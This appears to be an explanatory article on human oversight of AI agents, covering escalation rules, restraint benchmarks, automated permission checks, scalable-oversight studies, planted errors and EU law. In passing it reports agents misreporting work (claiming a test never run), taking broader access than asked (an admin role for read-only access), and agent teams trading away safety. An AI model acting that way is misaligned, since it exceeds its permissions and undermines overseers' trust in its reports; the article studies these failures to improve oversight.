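The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the supervisor is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an escalation percentage isn't an operating policy without the expected number of cases people will have to review. Escalating 10 per cent of claims means five hours of work on a day with 1,000 claims, but 15 hours if a recall triples the number.

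### Learning to defer

Researchers also train systems to decide when to hand a case to a human, a method called learning to defer. The system learns from examples that include both the correct answer and a human expert's answer. For each new case, it estimates how likely the expert is to be right and defers if that probability is at least as high as its confidence in its own best answer. This is the escalation rule with no penalty for asking and the same loss for every mistake.

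Most versions of learning to defer assume the expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms that suggests otherwise. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy patients in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and considers whether recent answers were correct. They tested it on image labelling, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent for one person and from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent for the person with the smallest gain. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's real answers, although the smallest could have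 been due to chance. Withholding information about recent answers from the system made little difference when the expert followed the usual pattern, but it mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats fatigue as a result of the system's own requests, as in the refund example. The system keeps the person's workload within set limits and learns which cases to send them. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods whatever share of the cases the person handled. But the simulated experts tired in patterns similar to those the system was trained on, and they never recovered during a session. The results suggest that planning for fatigue helps when designers know roughly how people tire, which they may not know in a real workplace.

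These tests also involved choosing from a short list of labels. An agent dealing with a dead man's refund has no such list, and the shop probably has too few similar claims to estimate how often its supervisors get them right.

### Waiting safely for an answer

A system that asks for help needs a safe state to wait in. An agent handling a refund claim can wait because the money stays in the shop's account, but a coding agent halfway through moving a database may first have to finish or undo the step. The system also has to tell someone it is waiting. In about 18 per cent of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but didn't explain that they had stopped or needed help.

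Whether stopping is safe can depend on how many systems stop. A driverless car that stops in one lane of a two-lane street delays the traffic behind it, but an ambulance can still get past. Suppose a district has 100 such streets, and each lane has room for one stopped car. If ten cars stop in random lanes, they block about 0.2 streets on average. If 100 cars stop, they block about 25. Ten times as many cars block roughly 110 times as many streets, because a street is blocked only when both of its lanes are full. Cars that are each waiting cautiously can therefore obstruct emergency services, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout.

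Designers need to work out what happens if a power cut or software fault stops a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They could have cars wait only in parking bays, or limit how many operate in one district. Circuit breakers at trading firms have the same weakness, since one firm can safely withdraw from a market only while others keep trading.

### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent can escalate a case only if it recognises that something is wrong. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential details in 300 coding and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated person about them. Four leading models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks when given all the details. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent of these tasks and about one in ten of the coding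 tasks. Agents often made a plausible assumption and carried on without asking.

These tasks required the agents to fill every gap, so ordinary work should fail less often. Approving a plan in advance also can't settle every question, because many gaps became visible only once work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description.

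Liu and colleagues tested restraint more directly with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models carried out 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59.1 per cent of those they should have stopped. They refused about equally often whether a task would change something or only provide information, so designers can't count on agents to be more careful with risky actions. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after it had appeared in a tool's output.

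Developers have released newer models since, but models that get better at tasks don't necessarily get better at holding back. In the study, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when researchers ask them to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it.

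Agents can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78 per cent of tasks, almost as often as with full instructions. The success rate was 50 per cent when they learned it 30 per cent of the way through. Agents that learned it 70 per cent of the way through did no better than those that never learned it. Learning which data to use still helped until about halfway through.

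Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A late question takes up a supervisor's time even if the answer can no longer save the work.

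Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. The model got better at asking questions and at completing tasks, including in a field it hadn't trained on.

### Cases that no filter flags

The refund calculation assumed that the agents' estimates of their own error rates were accurate. Even then, the 900 high-confidence claims would contain nine errors on average, a third of the day's total of 27. The supervisor would never see these errors, and finding them would take 45 hours of reading.

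Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the agents wrongly refuse 30 valid claims, each with 99 per cent confidence. The claims are small, the goods were sold locally, and no rule forbids refusing them. The shop could reverse the refusals, but nobody has a reason to check them. Requiring more than 99 per cent confidence for agents to decide alone would send these claims to the supervisor, along with nearly everything else. The shop needs a supervisor for cases its rules don't cover, but the filters that decide what the supervisor sees are also rules, or come from training on past cases, so they can miss those cases too.

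Some triggers don't depend on the agent's own doubts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that the software coordinating a group of agents should be able to request human review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. At the shop, the software could flag 30 refusals for the same kettle in one morning. Someone still has to choose which patterns count as unusual.

Random checks don't require anyone to foresee the problem. If the supervisor reads a random 60 of the 900 confident decisions, which takes three hours, they have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 30 wrong refusals. They must then recognise the mistake and look for others like it. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single odd case, such as the dead man's refund, which has only a one in 15 chance of being in the sample.

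### From approving to interrupting

People can also watch the agent and interrupt it when they notice a problem that no filter has flagged. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to around 9 per cent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

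Anthropic sees this as a shift towards active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, is less impressed, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption. Of the interruptions, 32 per cent were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17 per cent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the sessions.

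On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The study is also a limited guide to what new users will do. People who keep using Claude Code for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Manual approval was the default at the time, so many experienced users had probably begun by checking actions one at a time. Auto mode has since become the default for most users, and Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. New users can therefore start without seeing each action before it happens, and may have less chance to learn what a mistake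 looks like.

An overseer also has to notice that something is wrong before interrupting. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, so most of each agent's work happens while the engineer isn't watching.

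## Extending what the overseer can see and do

Software can watch AI agents while people are busy, or collect evidence that helps a person judge the agents' work later. Companies can also test and train their overseers and divide the oversight among more people. All of these measures add capacity, but adding it for familiar problems is much easier than adding it for unforeseen ones.

### Automated checks beside people

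In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused only six of the dangerous commands that Claude Code's automated check had missed. Requiring both the check and a person to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Those six were about 5 per cent of the check's 116 misses. People's overall catch rate was 13.6 per cent, so they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both people and the check missed them. Catching 16 would still have brought the total to only 90.5 per cent, so the main problem in this experiment was how little people noticed. The overlap between their mistakes and the check's would matter more with better reviewers.

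Suppose the refund shop has several automated checks, each of which catches 90 per cent of wrong refunds. If their mistakes are unrelated, one check lets through 10 per cent of the wrong refunds, two let through 1 per cent, and three let through 0.1 per cent. But suppose every check misses the same 5 per cent of wrong refunds, because they all rely on the same false customer record. Two checks then let through about 5.3 per cent and three let through 5.0 per cent, and adding more makes almost no difference. A warehouse worker who counts the returned kettles might catch only 4 per cent of wrong refunds. If those all came from the 5 per cent that every check misses, the worker would cut the remaining errors from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

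Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The check can catch some actions that nobody listed in advance, because it compares what the agent does with what the user asked for. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the check flagged the mismatch. That comparison is harder when the request is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous requests and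 found that it let through most of the actions it should have stopped. They note that these requests are much harder than ordinary use. But unforeseen cases are often ambiguous, since nobody has decided what should happen in them. A person may therefore help more by settling what the request means than by approving each command a second time.

### Help for human judges

Software can also help a person reach a judgment without making it for them. AI researchers study this as scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. In an encouraging early result, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided.

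*Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help judges who can already see an AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right. These judges have good reason to agree with the AI and few ways to tell when they shouldn't.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help that avoids this problem. At Google DeepMind, they had an AI system and people recruited online judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote among about five people judged 80.6 per cent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were correct 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

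Separate groups of people then got different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. Search results with quotations from websites worked best. The group that got these didn't see the AI's own verdict. When that verdict was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy by eight percentage points to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people. Another group saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the search results. They reached 86 per cent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

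With the search evidence, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent in an earlier round. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because many of the people could have done the task before. In a later round with more practised people, dividing up the sentences without any help reached 90.3 per cent. The search evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that measures the benefit of an assistant only once, with new staff, may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

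The method also relies on there being evidence to find. A search can turn up a page that contradicts a false sentence, but it is less likely to show what a shop owes a dead customer's daughter. People also never see the sentences that the AI is confidently wrong about.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when a system is more capable than its overseer. They had AI models play games in which one model oversees another, and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games for each one it loses. They estimated that when the overseen system led by 400 points in general capability, oversight would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time, depending on the game, even with a chain of intermediate models helping to oversee it. These rates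 fell as the gap widened. The highest figure is for judging a debate, where guessing would succeed half the time.

These percentages are projections from simplified games without human overseers, so they are of little use for predicting results in any real workplace. The differences between the games are more useful. In the debates, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In a game about finding hidden faults in code, extra capability helped the model that wrote the code more than the one inspecting it. An overseer's chance of success therefore depends on the form of the checking task as well as on the overall capability gap. For example, a refund supervisor may lose an argument with a capable agent about whether a customer is honest, but can still check whether the customer returned the kettle.

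### Displays and explanations

More information on a screen helps an overseer only if it is relevant to what has gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants had been warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

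In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required check. In 23, the extra checking was only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools should show what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements nobody has tested. They haven't tried this out. Such tools would probably help with requirements that somebody wrote down, but much less with those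 that everyone overlooked.

An explanation is most useful when it points the overseer to something they can check, such as a quotation or a line of code. If it mainly gives reasons to agree, it can make the overseer rely more on the AI without improving their judgment, as the AI's reasoning did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Asking the agent whether its work is correct has a similar weakness, because a misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also affect the agent's answer.

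Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. This can reveal that an agent reported a test it never ran. But a log may show that the agent sent a payment but not that the right person received it. To check that, the refund supervisor needs the bank's records, the courier's delivery scan or a call to the customer.

The two flights described earlier show why the source of information matters. The tail camera that revealed the Qantas leak didn't depend on the systems producing the fault messages. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning used the airspeed readings that had become unreliable, so another indicator fed by those sensors wouldn't have helped.

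Displays of independent evidence are the most promising kind for unforeseen cases, because an overseer can notice that two records disagree even if nobody predicted the mistake. For example, a supervisor who finds that the bank has paid out $4,000 more than the refund system recorded knows that something is wrong, even without knowing the cause yet.

Designers also need to consider how people use a display during a long shift. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI marked badly. When participants designed their own displays, they wanted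 to see the AI's strengths and weaknesses and to consult other overseers. The workshops explored what people want, so they don't show whether such a display would help them catch more errors.

There is little evidence from real workplaces to settle that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks.

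### Planted errors

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, which makes it hard for them to stay alert and for their employers to know how well they would detect one. Many airports therefore project stored pictures of weapons and explosives onto the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback, and lets the airport measure their performance.

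*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only one display in ten. In some sessions, the researchers also mixed in 50 displays with known targets and told participants afterwards where the target was. In those sessions, participants found more of the other targets, without a significant rise in false alarms. They also took longer to decide that a display contained no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

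In a further experiment, participants looked for both T and O, and the researchers planted one letter more often than the other. Detection of each letter improved in proportion to its share of the planted targets. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Planting one kind of mistake in the refund agents' work would therefore probably help supervisors find that kind, but might do little for a kind nobody thought to plant. An employer can plant a wider range of mistakes by drawing on other companies' incidents, though somebody has already seen those mistakes too.

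Planted errors also let the shop measure a supervisor's detection rate, which real work rarely allows. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the rate is 60 per cent, although the true rate could plausibly lie between 36 and 81 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 per cent. If the same supervisor also found nine real errors, there were probably about 15 in total, of which about six got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, the shop will overestimate how many real errors its supervisor catches.

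Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted test cases to decide when an overseer needs a break, different work or more training. They also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance. Overseers who know a bad score will count against them have a reason to learn to recognize the test cases, which would make the score useless.

Feedback on real work can help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants, halfway through the session, which of their programs had failed. Participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects before this and 51 per cent afterwards, though by then they had also had more practice. A visible failure may have a shorter effect. When a hidden defect came straight after a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed only one of 11. That last group contained six people, so the result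 is only suggestive. If it is confirmed, occasional tests will do little to keep people alert between tests.

### Practice drills

A drill tests the whole response, not just the ability to spot a mistake. *The CASE Framework* recommends that companies practise overriding their agents every quarter and record how long it takes. It also recommends introducing faults, such as shutting down an agent or feeding it a false result, to see whether the safeguards work. These proposals draw on practices at companies that run large computer services, and the paper doesn't measure whether they improve human oversight.

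Even so, a drill can answer practical questions easily. If the refund shop's bank allows 30 minutes to recall a payment, the shop can test on a quiet morning whether its staff manage it in time and whether the manager who has to agree answers the phone. Knight Capital might have discovered through a drill that it had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty trading system.

Drills are less useful if they always rehearse the same event, or leave out the confusion of a real one, as the Air France co-pilots' simulator exercise did. A company could invent a different problem each time and tell staff only what they would see in a real emergency. No drill can rehearse a response specific to an event nobody foresaw, but many such events call for the same first steps: stopping the damage, telling the right people and finding evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty system.

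### Sharing tasks as the workload changes

A company can also shift tasks between people and automation during the day, which psychologists call adaptive task allocation. In the simplest version, the automation takes over more tasks when people are busy, and people take some back when they have time.

Handing work back to overseers can improve their attention as well as fill quiet periods. In a 1996 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. Partway through, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout. All the participants knew what kind of failure to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that taking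 over would help people handle unfamiliar failures.

*The CASE Framework* proposes adjusting how much AI agents may decide alone according to how many mistakes they make. If a shop wants 98 per cent of 1,000 daily claims settled correctly, it has an "error budget" of (1 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 20 mistakes a day. As the agents use up the budget, they have to pass more decisions to people. The rule covers mistakes of any kind, including unforeseen ones, but only after somebody has found them. If supervisors find only half of the mistakes, the agents will have made 40 by the time the budget runs out.

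The two approaches can conflict in an emergency. Suppose a kettle recall triples the number of claims and the agents start refusing valid ones. A rule based on workload would let the agents settle more claims alone because the supervisor is overwhelmed, while a rule based on errors would send more claims to the supervisor, who has no time for them. The shop needs another response, such as holding all kettle claims until somebody has written a rule for them.

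Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. People caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the user may be a weaker safeguard than the check. But a run of blocked actions is a visible sign of trouble, and may lead the user to look more closely than they would at an ordinary approval request. The experiment didn't test this.

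### Dividing the work among people

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each with its own controller or small team, so it can handle more aircraft than one person could follow. When traffic is heavy, supervisors can split a sector in two, and at night they can combine several. Controllers hand each aircraft over as it crosses a boundary.

Handovers limit how much splitting airspace into more sectors can reduce each controller's workload. Suppose 20 aircraft an hour cross a region, and each needs six minutes of a controller's attention. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, too much for one person. Suppose every aircraft crosses every sector, and each handover takes half a minute from both controllers involved. With two sectors, each controller has an average of 70 minutes of work an hour, which is still too much. With four it is 45 minutes, and with eight it is 32.5. Adding more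 sectors never brings the average down to 20 minutes, because nearly all the remaining work is handovers.

Dividing oversight into sectors suits problems that stay within one sector. If the shop gives each supervisor a different type of product, the one who covers kettles can learn a lot about them and will probably handle an odd kettle claim better than a generalist would. But a software fault that makes every agent overpay by 2 per cent would look to each supervisor like a few small mistakes. A claim that fits no product type may also pass from one supervisor to the next.

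The British cybernetician Stafford Beer's viable system model applies Ashby's law to management and describes five functions that an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. At a shop's refund desk, for example, supervisors settle claims, and a shared list stops two of them from working on the same one. A manager assigns staff and sometimes reads claims directly instead of relying on reports. Someone watches for recalls, new kinds of fraud and changes in the law. The owner decides what the shop is trying to achieve, including what to do when refunding customers quickly conflicts with preventing fraud.

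Beer wanted the same structure to repeat at every level, so that each team could deal with most surprises without asking its managers. He also wanted an "algedonic" channel for urgent warnings, which would skip the usual layers of management. During the San Francisco blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie had to improvise such a channel by phoning Waymo's chief executive.

The model helps to find gaps in oversight. Many companies that use agents have people to approve actions but nobody whose job is to look for new kinds of problem, the function that matters most for unforeseen cases. There is much less evidence that adopting the whole model improves oversight. *The CASE Framework* builds on it and proposes sending the most serious alerts about AI agents straight to the responsible executive. But the paper's studies classify past failures, software tools and companies' current practices, and none compares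 organisations with and without Beer's arrangements.

### Naming someone responsible

Dividing work can leave nobody responsible for the result. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described a similar effect in emergencies, where people are less likely to help if they believe others are present. They called it diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

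Either a single agent or a team of agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 of those 28. Even if everyone else was discharged, the average cost would be $1,445 a patient, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose.

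Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. A group chat helped somewhat with the stronger models. The most reliable arrangement was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and name one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any part of it. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Naming a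 lead without writing down the requirements raised it by about 26 points, and writing them down without naming a lead raised it by about 15.

The agents' records suggest why a lead helped. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was leaving out patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the fault if it lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller and these behaviours explained it less well.

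The experiment used only Anthropic's models and had no human overseers, so it is indirect evidence about how to organise people. It also gave the agents a stated safety goal and a known kind of harm to look for. Even so, a lead who tests the complete system is more likely to encounter an unforeseen problem than eight specialists who test only their own parts, because many such problems appear only when the parts work together. At the refund desk, that person would follow a few claims each day from the customer's first message to the payment in the bank. Like the safety lead in the experiment, they would need permission to fix whatever they found wrong.

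## Authority, incentives and legal duties of overseers

A refund supervisor may have the training, evidence and permission to correct a wrong decision but still let it stand because correcting it would count against them at work. Employers decide what authority overseers have and what consequences they face for using it. Lawmakers have started to regulate that authority but have said much less about the consequences.

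### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** their actions can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
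- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or whose job is too dull to hold their attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. How fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the job. Someone watching a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems.

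Suppose the shop expects its supervisor to review 400 of the agents' decisions in an eight-hour day. Approving a decision takes one minute, so approving all 400 would leave 80 minutes to spare. Reversing a decision also requires a written report, which takes 20 minutes, so the supervisor can reverse only four a day without missing the target. If the agents get 2 per cent of claims wrong, about eight of the 400 decisions need reversing, and there may be 30 on the day of a kettle recall.

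This supervisor has causal power, since the button for reversing decisions works. But one minute per claim leaves little time to learn what happened, and it is hard to concentrate on hundreds of claims in a row. If the supervisor's bonus depends on the target, they also have a reason to approve claims they doubt. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as one thing that undermines oversight. They add that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may avoid doing so if they doubt they could justify the decision well.

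If the job punishes a response, the supervisor stops using it, which shrinks their effective variety, the range of responses they will actually use. Adding more buttons wouldn't help, but cutting the report to two minutes would raise the limit from four reversals a day to 40. The shop may have good reason to want reports, since supervisors sometimes reverse correct decisions. It could instead have a manager check a sample of both approvals and reversals, so that approving a claim is no longer the safer choice for the supervisor.

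Some overseers have even less power than they seem to. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". At the shop, this could be a button that flags a suspicious claim for a manager who never reads the flags.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields that the high-risk rules cover. The rules also cover AI built into certain products already subject to EU safety rules. They probably don't cover the refund agents, but would normally cover a tool that ranks job applicants.

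The main provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

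Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do, not what they want. An employer could therefore provide a working stop button and a trained overseer, then set a target that discourages the overseer from using the button. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job, but no court has yet had to interpret these duties.

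Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, although overseers are prone to others.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, given the earlier evidence that training and instructions don't prevent it. The duty also falls on the provider, while the deployer controls some of the causes, such as the overseer's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias usually requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. A single wrong approval proves little, since a careful person could have made the same mistake. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to the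 latest research on how people work with AI.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. If each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second checker follows the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent.

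EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these settings. In one study of live face recognition in London, police officers judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for systems in the listed fields were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2027, but an amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed both. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first group now starts on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028.

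### Asking people to do what they can't

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of such rules, and examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee confirm each decision. Others tell staff to use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

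Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The judges had the authority to disagree and were willing to use it, but their discretion added new errors and biases.

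The evidence on human oversight is mixed. Green mentions a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite the same study and warn against dismissing human oversight altogether before working out when it is effective.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. Austria's public employment service similarly promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

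Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, which it may not if the decision depends heavily on individual circumstances. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that they can. Researchers would test this oversight with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in a similar way.

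Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, because it can run a test far more easily than the people affected by its decisions. But a test needs cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, so staff could do well on it and still miss a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Researchers can reduce this problem by including errors that the staff haven't been trained to find, but they still have to think of those errors themselves.

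Green also argues that even perfect oversight would do harm by making unjust systems harder to oppose. This is a serious objection to systems that would be wrong to use no matter how accurate they were, as Green believes is true of police face recognition, but it doesn't justify leaving refund agents unsupervised.

### Who takes the blame

Overseers can also be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

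One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, and the readings operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet managers had known for weeks about the recurring pipe problem that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

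The operators had plenty of power to affect what happened but a poor understanding of the situation, so by Sterz and colleagues' definition they were not fully responsible for the outcome.

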